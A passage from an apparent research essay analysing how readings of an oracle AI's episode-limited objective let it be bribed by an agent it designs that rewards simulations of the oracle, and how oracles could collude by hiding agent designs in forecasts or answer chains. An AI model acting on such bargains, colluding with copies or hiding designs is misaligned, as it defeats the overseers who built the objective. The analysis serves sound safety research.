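| Physically selfish | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

The two selfish Beauties behave differently because of a world in which one of them doesn't exist. The own-run reading has the same problem. If the firm builds the sound design, the paying agent never exists and its simulations never happen. An oracle inside such a simulation therefore has to value a world in which its own run never happens. On the physical view the value is 0, since its own run earns nothing there. On the psychological view it is 0.9, the reward of the office run, the only matching run in that world. The words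 "this episode" do not settle which value is right. In a footnote, Armstrong says he thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

He also notes that the size of the numbers matters when an agent's preferences are a mixture. The total Beauty's expected gain, 1 − ³⁄₂*x*, is exactly twice that of the physically selfish one. On their own, the two behave identically, but in a mixture the total part pulls harder. For an oracle, the imbalance can be far larger than a factor of two. Suppose an objective gives weight 1 − *p* to the original-run reading and weight *p* to the total reading. In the case of the paying agent, the sound design scores 0.9 and the paying agent's design scores

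$$(1-p)\cdot 0.8 + p\cdot 99.8 = 0.8 + 99p$$

The paying agent's design scores higher when *p* exceeds 0.1/99, or about 0.001. If the mixture contains the average reading instead, the design scores 0.8 + 0.198*p*, which exceeds 0.9 only when *p* is above about 0.505. An objective that is almost entirely about the original run can therefore still favour the paying agent if it gives a small weight to the total reading, though the same weight on the average reading would not change the result in this example.

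### Which reading is the natural one?

Facts about the hardware do not show which of these readings is correct. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) treats the boundary between one agent and the next as something designers choose, a task he calls identity design. (He also co-wrote the joint-simulation paper discussed earlier.) The rules of chess or poker make it clear who the players are, but it is less clear with self-driving cars. A manufacturer may update all its cars together, using data recorded from many of them, so it is awkward to think of each car as having its own AI. Yet an owner may expect her car to put her safety first, and if it doesn't, fewer people may buy a technology that would save lives.

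Conitzer adds that the boundaries can differ from one aspect of a system to another. Cars could share all their data and still decide selfishly for their own passengers. BoMAI already has such a split between what it learns from and what it maximises. An oracle's runs could similarly share weights but have separate rewards. Conitzer's paper is a research agenda and gives no rule for drawing these boundaries, but it suggests judging a boundary by its purpose. The purpose of an episode-limited objective is to leave the oracle with nothing to gain from what happens after the episode.

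The original-run reading serves that purpose best and matches what the designers had in mind. It also fits one ordinary use of the words. A student told to do well in "this exam" has not done better if someone copies out her answers years later and gives the copy full marks.

It is harder to say what makes a run the original. The eight parallel samples have equal claims to being the original. "Original" can't mean "earliest", because the parts supplier's system may have simulated the episode before Monday. On this reading, an oracle inside a simulation would also have to treat the reward it is about to receive as worthless and work for a score on another machine. The agents in the joint-simulation games show that such a goal is coherent, but it is an odd interpretation of "this episode".

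On the update reading, it doesn't matter which run came first. This reading fits Redwood Research's definition of an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. On this definition, an episode need not correspond to a transcript. If developers train a model to confess when it has cheated on a task, and they reward the confession separately, the confession is a distinct episode. Work from several transcripts belongs to one episode if it earns a single shared reward. A simulated run with its own reward would be a separate episode from Monday's, even though its inputs are identical.

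A drawback of the update reading is that it may count no runs once training is over. If so, *W* is zero and all designs are equally good. Redwood Research accepts that it is unclear how a reward-seeking system would behave in that case, but thinks the system may well act as though it were still in training.

The other drawback is that a paying agent can also carry out training. Suppose it follows each of its 99 simulations with a training step on its own copy of the weights. Each simulated run then has *u_i* = 1, and the update score of the paying agent's design rises from 0.8 to 99.8. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify whose training counts, and on which copy. Redwood Research raises a related worry about a model that monitors another instance of itself. If that instance seized control, it could use very few resources to reward the monitor afterwards for letting it through.

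The total reading needs neither an original run nor a training process, and it treats identical runs alike. It also has some precedent in the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which sums rewards over the timesteps of an episode. Summing over runs as well is a small extension. But people who ask for a high reward in an episode are not usually asking for more copies of the episode.

Even counting the copies can be difficult. Some safety-critical computers perform every calculation on two processors and compare the results to catch faults. If that counts as two runs, moving the oracle to such a computer doubles its total reward without changing anything the firm cares about.

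The average reading gives the same score whether the computer has one processor or two. Engineers also often judge a system with random outputs by its mean score over repeated runs, because the mean is a good estimate of how a typical run will score. The mean is a much worse guide if 99 of the 100 scores come from an agent that exists because of the AI's answer, since the engineer's own score then has a weight of only 1%.

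An average also depends on which runs it covers. Armstrong shows this with a Beauty who averages over a larger population. If she cares about Ω other people besides her copies, her expected gain is half of

$$\frac{2(1-x)}{2+\Omega} - \frac{x}{1+\Omega}$$

Her limit is £1/2 when Ω is zero and rises towards £2/3 as Ω grows, even though the bet stays the same. A Beauty who adds up gains also has a limit of £2/3.

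The same difficulty arises for an oracle with runs that nearly match. Suppose the average also includes 900 runs with slightly different prompts, which score 0.9 each whatever the oracle prints on Monday. The sound design still scores 0.9, while the paying agent's design drops from 0.998 to about 0.91. Including runs that neither design affects cuts its lead to a tenth of what it was.

The own-run reading follows the grammar most closely, since "this" is an indexical and each run is a separate occasion of its use. It also fits one way Conitzer suggests of drawing boundaries between agents. He says we may think of a system as multiple agents if two of its nodes share no information, or if the designers erase a node's memory as it begins to represent a new user. By this test, runs of a language model that begin with no memory of one another would be separate agents, each with its own reward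 to pursue.

Runs with identically worded goals can therefore have different aims. Armstrong compares this to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. In the case of the paying agent, the office run earns more by printing the sound design, while a run inside one of the agent's simulations earns 1 if it prints the paying agent's design. The two runs share a policy, so they cannot choose separately. The oracle must choose one policy by weighing the possible runs against each other, which requires the credences *c*₀ to *c_N*. None of the other readings requires these. If the oracle were certain that it was in the office, *c*₀ would be 1, and the own-run reading would give the same scores as the original-run reading, 0.9 for the sound design and 0.8 for the paying agent's.

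## How does each reading change the oracle's stake in the agent it designs?

In the example of the sound design and the agent that rewards the oracle, the firm was certain to build the agent and the agent was certain to give the reward. An oracle choosing a design on Monday could not be certain of either. The firm might shelve the design, a reviewer might find the code that gives the reward, or the agent might never get the oracle's weights.

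Let *q* be the probability that, if the oracle prints the paying agent's design, the firm builds the agent and the agent simulates *N* matching runs, giving each a reward of 1. Otherwise nobody simulates anything. The engineer still scores the sound design at 0.9 and the paying agent's design at 0.8.

The oracle's stake is its expected score from printing the paying agent's design minus its expected score from printing the sound design. If the stake is positive, the oracle prints the paying agent's design. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration.

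### How likely must payment be?

Under the original-run reading, only the engineer's score counts, so the stake is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 for every *q* and *N*. The update reading gives the same stake as long as only the developers' own training counts, so the paying agent's design never wins under either reading.

Under the total reading, the simulations add *qN* to the expected score. Under the average reading, the mean stays at 0.8 if the plan fails and rises to (0.8 + *N*)/(*N* + 1) if it succeeds, a gain of 0.2*N*/(*N* + 1). The stakes are therefore

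$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{original}} = \Delta_{\text{update}} &= -0.1 \\
\Delta_{\text{total}} &= qN - 0.1 \\
\Delta_{\text{average}} &= 0.2\,q\,\frac{N}{N+1} - 0.1
\end{aligned}$$

The total stake is positive when *qN* is above 0.1. An agent with one chance in a thousand of paying needs just over 100 simulations, and one with a chance in a million needs just over 100,000. Nothing in the objective limits *N*, so the stake can be positive for any probability above zero if there are enough simulations.

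Under the average reading, *q* has to be above 0.5 however large *N* is, because *N*/(*N* + 1) is always below 1. With a single simulation, even an agent that is certain to pay only ties, because the mean of 0.8 and 1 is 0.9.

A total capped at 1 has the same threshold of 0.5. The cap limits the gain from success to 0.2, and a single simulated run with a reward of 0.2 reaches the cap.

| Reading | *q* = 0.01, *N* = 5 | *q* = 0.01, *N* = 99 | *q* = 0.01, *N* = 1,000,000 | *q* = 0.6, *N* = 99 |
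|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original-run or update | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.05 | 0.89 | 9,999.9 | 59.3 |
| Average | −0.098 | −0.098 | −0.098 | 0.019 |
| Total, capped at 1 | −0.098 | −0.098 | −0.098 | 0.02 |

The figure of 0.5 comes from the engineer's two scores. If she gives the sound design *a* and the paying agent's design *b*, the threshold under the average reading, with many simulations, is

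$$q > \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

If she scored the paying agent's design at 0.89, the threshold would drop to 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. If she could not tell the two designs apart, any chance of payment would be enough. If the sound design had a perfect score of 1, the chance of payment could not make her prefer the other design under the average reading.

The oracle writes the designs, so it can change this gap. It could take the sound design and add a small routine, where the engineer is unlikely to look, that rewards the oracle by running simulations. The agent would still be good at warehouse work, and the design might score 0.89 instead of 0.8. Comparing one honest design with one clumsy one therefore probably makes the average reading look safer than it is.

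The threshold also assumes that Monday's episode has only one ordinary run. Suppose a thousand firms send the same undated request, so that all their runs match, and 999 of the runs print the sound design. If the oracle gives up 0.1 in the remaining run, the average over the thousand falls by only 0.0001. But a single agent that rewards the oracle in enough simulations would raise the average from 0.9 to nearly 1. With *M* ordinary runs and *N* simulations, where *N* is far larger than *M*, the threshold is 1/(*M* + 1), which is 0.5 for one run and about 0.001 for a thousand.

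### Cause and effect

Causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, ranks actions by what they would cause. Some rival theories also consider what a choice reveals about the choices of similar decision-makers, or treat it as settling what every copy of the decision-maker does. One might hope that an agent that rewards simulations of the past would tempt only an oracle with a more unusual way of reasoning than the causal one.

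That hope is mistaken under the total and average readings. The oracle prints a design, the firm builds the agent, and the agent runs the simulations and hands out the rewards. Each step causes the next. The oracle only has to foresee the consequences of its answer and count the simulated rewards among them.

The sealed room of Cohen and colleagues is meant to fix *r*₀ before the operator leaves, but *r*₁ to *r_N* come later. If the objective counts them, what happens outside the room matters to the oracle again.

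The causal argument is simplest if the agent rewards every simulated run, whatever the simulated oracle prints. The agent exists only because the office run printed its design, so it doesn't need to test the simulated runs too. If the agent rewards only simulated runs that print its design, the oracle in the office also has to predict what its copies will print. A causal reasoner treats their outputs as facts its own choice does not control.

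Suppose the oracle expects a fraction *s* of the simulated runs to print the paying agent's design, and the agent gives the rest a reward of 0. The total stake is *qNs* − 0.1, so a small *s* only increases the number of simulations the agent needs. Under the average reading, many simulations bring the mean close to *s*, and the paying agent's design can win only if *s* is above 0.9. An average-reading oracle that expects its copies to print the sound design would therefore print it too.

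An oracle's answer cannot cause some simulated rewards. For example, the parts supplier's forecasting system might have simulated Monday's episode on the previous Friday and rewarded every run that printed the paying agent's design. Monday's answer cannot cause Friday's rewards. An oracle with the total reading has a stake in them only if it treats its choice as settling what the Friday runs printed, or at least as evidence of it.

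| Reading | What creates a stake in simulations that Monday's answer causes | What creates a stake in simulations that it does not cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original-run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Update | Nothing, unless the simulating agent's own training counts | Nothing, unless that training counts and the oracle links its choice to its copies' choices |
| Total | Causal reasoning, if *qN* is large enough | A link between the oracle's choice and its copies' choices |
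| Average | Causal reasoning, if *q* is large enough | A link between the oracle's choice and its copies' choices |
| Own-run | Some credence that the oracle is in a simulation | Some credence that the oracle is in a simulation |

### Oracles that reward each other

Stuart Armstrong described similar stakes for both oracle designs he and O'Rourke had proposed. His cases involve several oracles but no simulations, so they can arise even under the original-run reading.

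In the first case, two counterfactual oracles each make a forecast, and each has an independent chance of an erasure. An oracle can print an honest forecast or hide an agent's design in it, perhaps in the last decimal places, where it barely reduces accuracy. Suppose an erasure hides the second oracle's forecast while people read the first oracle's forecast and build the agent hidden there. If the second forecast also contains a design, the agent makes that forecast come true. To do this, it only has to control the quantity the second oracle forecast, and doesn't have to free the oracle.

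The same thing happens in reverse if an erasure hides only the first forecast. Neither oracle receives a reward if people read both forecasts, and nobody builds an agent if they read neither.

To put invented numbers on this, let each erasure have a probability of 1%. An honest forecast earns 0.9 on average if an erasure hides it. A forecast with a hidden design earns 0.85 without an agent's help and 1 with it. Given that an erasure hides one oracle's forecast, people still read the other's 99 times in 100. If both oracles hide designs, each can therefore expect

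$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.85 = 0.9985$$

in the only situation that pays, compared with 0.9 if both are honest.

An oracle gains nothing from its own agent, because people can build that agent only after reading the forecast, and in that case the oracle's reward is 0. The design hidden in the forecast helps only the other oracle, so including it makes sense only as part of a bargain between the two.

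Douglas Hofstadter calls the reasoning behind such a bargain superrationality. Oesterheld, who co-wrote the joint-simulation paper, describes it as the idea that we should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate. Armstrong accepts that two oracles will not trade this way if they reason only causally.

He also shows that making only one oracle reason causally does not prevent the trade. Suppose the second oracle commits itself to hiding a design, and the first knows the second's code well enough to predict this. The first can infer that people will probably build the second's agent, which will favour a forecast with a hidden design. Hiding a design is then the first oracle's best answer, even by causal reasoning alone. Armstrong therefore does not rely on causal reasoning as a safeguard when somebody else runs the other oracle.

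Low-bandwidth oracles don't need superrationality. They receive rewards in the world where people read their answers, so an agent that people build from those answers can reward them. In Armstrong's second case, the oracles answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. Together, the answers are long enough to describe a dangerous agent, though no single answer is.

Suppose ten oracles each supply one piece of the agent's design, in order. The last one sees the other nine pieces in place and supplies its own because the finished agent will give it the maximum reward. The ninth oracle foresees this and supplies its piece too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier oracle. If the oracles had to answer at the same time and in isolation, causal reasoning would no longer lead them to cooperate.

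This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke want the first oracle to receive its reward before the second one runs. If the engineers can't check the first half of an answer until the second half arrives, neither oracle has received its reward when somebody reads the combined message.

The first oracle in a chain takes a risk by supplying a piece of the design. Suppose it earns 0.9 for an honest answer, 0.8 for a piece of the design if the chain fails, and 1 for the piece if the chain succeeds. Supplying the piece then has the higher expected reward only if the chain's probability of success is above 0.5. If each of the nine later oracles supplies its piece with probability 0.95, and the firm is certain to build the finished agent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. If each supplies its piece with probability 0.9 instead, the chain's probability of success falls to about 0.39,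 and the first oracle does better to answer honestly.

A limit on each oracle's reward helps here because the agent can only raise one run's reward from 0.8 to 1, which can't make up for a low chance of success. An agent that rewards simulated runs can add more of them instead, so the threshold is much lower under the total reading.

### Does a simulated reward come in time?

For the chain of low-bandwidth oracles, Armstrong requires that the agent give every oracle its reward within the length of that oracle's episode.

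Whether a simulation of Monday's episode meets this condition depends on whether we measure time by date or by timestep. By date, the reward comes far too late, because the engineer entered her score on Monday and the agent runs its simulations years afterwards. But the formula for the episode-limited objective uses timesteps. A simulated run goes through the same timesteps as Monday's episode and receives its reward at one of them, so by that measure the reward is on time.

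A time limit in steps therefore prevents the agent from adding to the office run's reward, but not from rewarding simulated runs. This limit is enough under the original-run reading, but under the total and average readings the objective would also need a calendar date.

In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research discusses AIs that aim to perform well in training and evaluation. It expects many of them to have no interest in what happens years later, because success in training depended only on more immediate consequences. A total-reading oracle of this kind would ignore an agent that could reward it only after ten years. Redwood Research speculates that AIs without this time limit might in effect behave like schemers, because they expect future AIs to take over and reward those that helped.

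A preference for earlier rewards gives less protection than a cut-off date. Suppose a total-reading oracle halves the weight of a reward for every year of delay. After ten years, a reward has 1/1,024 of its original weight, so the threshold for *qN* rises from 0.1 to 102.4. An agent with one chance in a thousand of delivering the reward now needs more than 102,400 simulations instead of 100. An agent with enough computers could still run that many.

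### Competing payers

So far, only the paying agent has offered the oracle rewards for choosing it. The sound agent could also simulate Monday's episode and reward the oracle for having printed the sound design. The firm, the developers or anyone else with the weights and the log could do the same.

Let the sound agent pay with probability *q_s* over *N_s* simulations and the paying agent with probability *q_p* over *N_p*. Each simulated run again earns 1. Under the total reading, the stake becomes

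$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = q_p N_p - q_s N_s - 0.1$$

If *q_s* is 0.5 and *q_p* is 0.01, the paying agent has to run more than 50 times as many simulations as the sound agent to win. Whether the stake is positive or negative now depends on who the oracle expects to pay more.

Under the average reading, rewards for the sound design can raise its score only from 0.9 to 1. With many simulations on both sides, the oracle's stake is 0.2*q_p* − 0.1*q_s* − 0.1. If *q_s* is 0.5, the paying agent's design wins only when *q_p* is above 0.75. If the sound agent is certain to pay (*q_s* = 1), the paying agent's design cannot win. Under the total reading, either side can always outbid the other by running more simulations.

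A simulator that exists whatever the oracle prints can distort the average more. Suppose that, with probability *q*, a third party reads Monday's answer in the log and then simulates the episode a great many times. It gives each run 1 if the office run printed the rewarding agent's design and 0 if it printed the sound one. The rewarding agent need never run a simulation. The expected averages are 0.9(1 − *q*) for the sound design and 0.8(1 − *q*) + *q* for the other, so the sound design has the lower expected average once *q* is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

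The threshold falls from 0.5 because the third party can make a threat as well as an offer. Rewards of 0 lower an average but don't change a total, so if rewards range from 0 to 1, an oracle with the total reading responds only to the offer.

Redwood Research argues that rewarding an AI takes so few resources that whoever ends up in power may well reward past behaviour they approve of, either directly or through simulations. It calls it plausible, but quite uncertain, that adversaries who never communicate with an AI could influence it in this way. An AI that responds to such distant incentives would have to guess who will be in power.

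Developers can compete for this influence. Redwood Research suggests that developers make their continued control look likely and desirable to the AI, and reward actions that support it. It also considers giving the AI false beliefs about who is likely to win, but warns that this would probably make the AI's strategic advice worse. In the warehouse example, an honest promise to reward sound designs would raise *q_s*. But developers who make such a promise teach an oracle to care about rewards that arrive after its episode, which the episode-limited objective was supposed to prevent.

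### A record and a reason

*q* is the probability that several conditions all hold. Suppose the firm builds the paying agent with probability 0.5, the agent then obtains the weights and the log with probability 0.1, and it then pays with probability 0.02. This makes *q* 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. The average stake is then firmly negative, but the total stake turns positive with 101 simulations.

To simulate a matching episode, the agent needs the exact request, including its date. The firm might try to lower *q* by deleting Monday's log, but the oracle can copy a short request into the design, for instance as a comment in the code. It can't do the same with its own weights, because a large model has billions of them and someone would notice an attachment that large. Guarding the weights therefore offers more protection than deleting the log. For a low-bandwidth oracle, even the request may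 be too long to pass on.

Even if the agent has everything it needs to run the promised simulations, it must still want to run them. By the time it can, it already exists, and running them can't change what the oracle printed. An agent that cared only about its own plans would use the computing time for those instead. If the oracle foresees this, the agent's promise won't influence what it prints.

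Philosophers study this problem with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. It lands tails, and the predictor asks you for £100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you £10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Paying now brings you nothing, but before the coin landed, anyone would have wanted to be the sort of person who pays.

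Wei Dai applied this to a related case of Armstrong's, in which a hostile agent that people would build anyway rewards an oracle for getting them to build it sooner. He pointed out that the oracle needs only causal reasoning, while the agent has to be willing to pay in counterfactual mugging. An oracle that designs the agent has an easier task, because it can make rewarding the oracle one of the agent's goals instead of relying on the agent to honour a bargain. The oracle still risks the firm noticing that goal or later training it away.

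### Can an oracle hand over its goal?

Copying the oracle's own goal into the design, the simplest way to try to produce a loyal agent, fails if that goal contains an indexical. If the agent's goal is to maximise the reward of "this episode", those words refer to the agent's episode, so the oracle gets no benefit.

Wei Dai examines selfish goals of this kind in *Where do selfish values come from?* He considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

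- The agent values what it perceives, like AIXI, an idealised reward-maximiser.
- The agent has a fixed goal about the world, which includes a detailed description of the agent itself from the moment of its creation.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about those who have not made the same observation.

He finds that agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to change themselves into something else. An agent with a fixed description of itself does not have this problem.

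In the discussion below the essay, he illustrates the instability with an agent about to be copied. One of the copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish agent wants that future copy to choose the two units. Afterwards, the copy cares only about its own pleasure and takes the one unit. The original agent would therefore want to give up this kind of selfishness before being copied.

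One commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* compares a goal about oneself to a number in a computer's memory that marks a position in a file. The number still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but not if they copy only the number to a computer with different files. Another commenter suggests that a selfish agent could get around this by writing an AI that cares about its maker. The maker has to replace "me" with a name or description that still refers to the maker when somebody else uses it.

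The original-run, total and average readings don't require this translation. Their goals rank plain worlds, so an oracle can give them to an agent once it has specified which system and which inputs they concern. An agent with the original-run goal would have little to do, because the engineer's score is in the past and only the record of it can still change. The total and average goals both give an agent a reason to run simulations, but they lead to very different agents.

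Suppose an agent that has run 99 simulations considers running 9,900 more. This would add 9,900 to its score under the total goal but less than 0.002 under the average goal, because the mean is already 0.998. An agent with the total goal always gains from acquiring another computer, so it could be dangerous on a much larger scale. An agent with the average goal soon has little to gain from more simulations, although it would still have a reason to stop people from running matching episodes with low scores.

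An oracle with the own-run reading has to reword its goal for the agent. It could tell the agent to reward every run of these weights that receives these inputs. That description covers the oracle's own run if that run is one of the agent's simulations, but it also covers all the other matching runs, which don't count toward the oracle's objective. To write a narrower description, the oracle would have to know which run it was in.

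## Does it matter that the oracle cannot tell which run it is in?

An oracle in a simulation of Monday's episode reads the same request as the oracle in the office, so it can't tell from its inputs which run it is in. Whether this affects its answer depends on what it wants. Which runs its objective counts is a question about what it values, not about which run it believes it is in, so an oracle could be almost certain that it is in a simulation and still care only about the engineer's score.

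The original-run reading produces an oracle like that. Let *p* be its credence that it is in a simulation, and suppose its choice affects only the run it is in. The engineer again scores the sound design at 0.9 and the paying agent's design at 0.8. If the oracle is in the office, printing the paying agent's design lowers the score by 0.1. If it is in a simulation, nothing it prints can change the engineer's score. Printing the paying agent's design therefore changes the expected score by −0.1(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 1. Even at *p* = 0.99, the oracle should answer as if it were in the office. It would have no reason to prefer either design only if it were certain of being in a simulation.

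### When the belief changes the answer

Under the own-run reading, the oracle wants a high reward in whichever run it is in. Suppose the paying agent gives a simulated run 1 for printing its design and 0 for printing the sound one. The expected scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sound design:}\quad & 0.9(1-p) + 0\cdot p \\
\text{paying agent's design:}\quad & 0.8(1-p) + 1\cdot p
\end{aligned}$$

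The paying agent's design scores higher when *p* exceeds 0.1(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. A one-in-ten credence that it is in a simulation is enough for the oracle, because it risks only 0.1 in the office to gain 1 in a simulation.

If the oracle loses *g* by printing the design in the office and gains *d* by printing it in a simulation, the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *d*). If the design is sound but contains a hidden routine that rewards the oracle, the engineer might score it at 0.89. Then *g* is 0.01 and the threshold drops to about 1%. But if the agent rewards every simulated run whatever the oracle prints, *d* is 0 and an own-run oracle has no reason to print the agent's design at any *p*. Rewarding every run can still sway an oracle with the total reading.

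The belief can also matter under the total and average readings. It matters to a causal reasoner that picks an answer only for its own run, but not to an oracle that picks one answer for all its runs at once. Suppose the parts supplier's forecasting system simulated Monday's episode 99 times on Friday and rewarded each run on the same terms. An oracle that knows it is in the office on Monday can't cause Friday's rewards. But an oracle that might be in one of Friday's runs might raise the total by 1 and the average by 0.01 by printing the paying agent's design. If it is in the office, the same answer would lower the total by 0.1 and the average by 0.001. The gain is ten times the loss either way, so the threshold is again 1/11.

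Armstrong warns that oracles may collude. A causal reasoner that doesn't know which oracle it is, or whether it is in a simulation, can act much like one that coordinates with its copies, just by choosing the policy that would be best for all of them. In the supplier's case, the office run might print the paying agent's design as if it had made a deal with Friday's copies, when it has only allowed for the possibility of being one of them. Armstrong's remedy is to tell the oracle which position to assume.

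### Two answers that sustain themselves

The paying agent runs its simulations only if the office run prints the agent's design, so *p* depends on what oracles like this one print. Suppose the firm is certain to build the agent, the agent then simulates the episode 99 times, and nobody else runs a matching simulation.

If the oracle expects all its runs to print the sound design, it should conclude that there are no simulations, so *p* is 0 and it prints the sound design. If it expects all its runs to print the paying agent's design, it should conclude that there are 100 runs, 99 of them simulated. With equal weight on every run, *p* is then 0.99, and it prints the paying agent's design. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so the own-run reading alone doesn't determine which design the oracle prints.

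The sound answer is much easier to upset. Suppose each run prints the paying agent's design with probability *x*, perhaps because a language model picks its words partly at random. There are then on average 99*x* simulated runs for every office run, and

$$p = \frac{99x}{1+99x}$$

This exceeds 1/11 once *x* is above 0.1/99, or about 0.001. An oracle that expects more than one slip in about 1,000 runs would do better to print the paying agent's design every time. If the agent ran a million simulations, one slip in ten million would be enough. The sound answer also depends on no one else paying. With the supplier's 99 simulations on Friday, *p* is at least 0.99 whatever the oracle expects its runs to print.

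### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes the closest philosophical case. Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

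Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the real Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender. Not caring what happens to duplicates would protect him only if he knew he wasn't one. His values are selfish in the own-run sense, so his decision depends on who he believes he is. Under the original-run reading, he would care only about whether the real Dr. Evil destroys the Earth, and would refuse to surrender even if he were almost certain he was the duplicate.

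Dr. Evil's memories don't help him tell whether he is the duplicate, because the duplicate has the same memories. A log that places the oracle in the office is no better evidence, because the paying agent can copy it. But the duplicate, like the supplier's simulations on Friday, exists whatever Dr. Evil decides, whereas the paying agent's simulations depend on what the office run prints.

Elga is somewhat uneasy with the conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by setting up hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could reply with thousands, and he could reply with millions. The firm could enter a similar race by replaying Monday's episode with honest scores. If the replays match the original and follow the engineer's scoring, the sound design also scores 0.1 more in each of them.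 Outweighing 99 simulations that offer a reward would take 990 honest replays, because each simulation offers ten times as much as a replay.

### Must the credences be equal?

Elga bases his verdict on a principle of indifference: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart. By this principle, an oracle that knows its world contains one office run and 99 simulations should have a credence of 0.01 that it is in any given run. The principle does not determine how likely it is that the oracle's world contains any simulations. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to indistinguishable situations in different possible worlds, since you would then have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person.

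His argument for the principle uses a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In the ordinary version, Al and the duplicate both wake up, whichever way the coin lands. In a version called Coma, only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Let *a* be the credence that Al should have in being Al in the ordinary version. Waking in Coma tells him that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. His credence in heads should then be

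$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)}$$

Elga claims that Al has learned nothing about the coin, so this should still be 0.1. It equals 0.1 only if *a* is 1/2, which is what the principle requires.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, call this argument circular. In Coma, the coin determines who wakes, so Al's beliefs about who he is bear on how it landed. If *a* is 0.9, the formula gives a credence in heads of 0.5, which is consistent. His credence stays at 10% only if he already thought the two identities equally likely. Elga replied to them by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the claim about Coma as an independently appealing premise. Azhar and colleagues don't find it appealing, although they regard equal credence as a reasonable default.

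This objection matters for an oracle near the threshold. Suppose there is one office run and one simulation. Indifference between them makes *p* 0.5, which favours the paying agent's design. An oracle that starts out 95% confident that it is in the office has a *p* of 0.05 and prints the sound design. If Azhar and colleagues are right, such an oracle isn't contradicting itself.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to assigning an exact probability at all. He distinguishes risk, where there are good reasons for a particular probability, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where there are none. New information can turn risk into uncertainty. In his example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she learns that Mack has won, the claim that his die landed on 2 becomes as uncertain for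 her as the claim that horse 2 won. Weatherson thinks that waking in Coma likewise turns Al's risk about the coin into uncertainty.

He prefers to represent such beliefs by a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8. But if an oracle's *p* ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, the range would include 1/11, and the oracle would need another rule to choose a design.

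Weatherson also shows that indifference conflicts with standard probability theory when there are infinitely many duplicates. A person who gives equal credence to being each duplicate must set that credence to 0, because any positive credence would make the total exceed 1. These credences then add up to 0, but they should add up to 1 because the person is certain to be one of the duplicates. An agent that never stopped simulating Monday's episode would put the oracle in this position.

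Ordinary methods of revising beliefs don't settle the matter. Lewis thought that very little in decision theory would change if centred worlds replaced worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* disagrees, because the standard rule for learning from evidence never makes someone doubt what they were certain of. A professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon would, under this rule, stay certain all day. The rule also can't describe how Dr. Evil, who was certain of his identity, comes to doubt it after reading the message.

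### When the number of runs is uncertain

Indifference does not determine *p* if the paying agent might never run its simulations. Suppose the oracle prints the paying agent's design in every run, but the agent simulates *N* further runs only with probability *q*. The oracle then has to compare a world with *N* + 1 runs to a world with one run.

Two economists, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe two rules for similar cases, in which a person can't tell which of several identical moments of choice they have reached. Under a counting rule, each run has the full probability of its world as its weight, so a world with more runs gets more weight in total. Under a sharing rule, each world keeps its original probability, and its runs divide that probability equally. For the oracle, the rules give

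$$p_{\text{counting}} = \frac{qN}{1+qN}, \qquad p_{\text{sharing}} = \frac{qN}{N+1}$$

The table shows the results for 99 simulations, along with the design an own-run oracle would print if it expected its other runs to print the paying agent's design.

| *q* | *p*, counting rule | Design | *p*, sharing rule | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Paying agent's | 0.99 | Paying agent's |
| 0.2 | 0.952 | Paying agent's | 0.198 | Paying agent's |
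| 0.01 | 0.497 | Paying agent's | 0.0099 | Sound |
| 0.001 | 0.0901 | Sound | 0.00099 | Sound |

Under the counting rule, the threshold is *qN* = 0.1, the same as for the total reading. Under the sharing rule, *p* can never exceed *q*, so an agent with less than a 1 in 11 chance of keeping its promise can't succeed, no matter how many simulations it offers.

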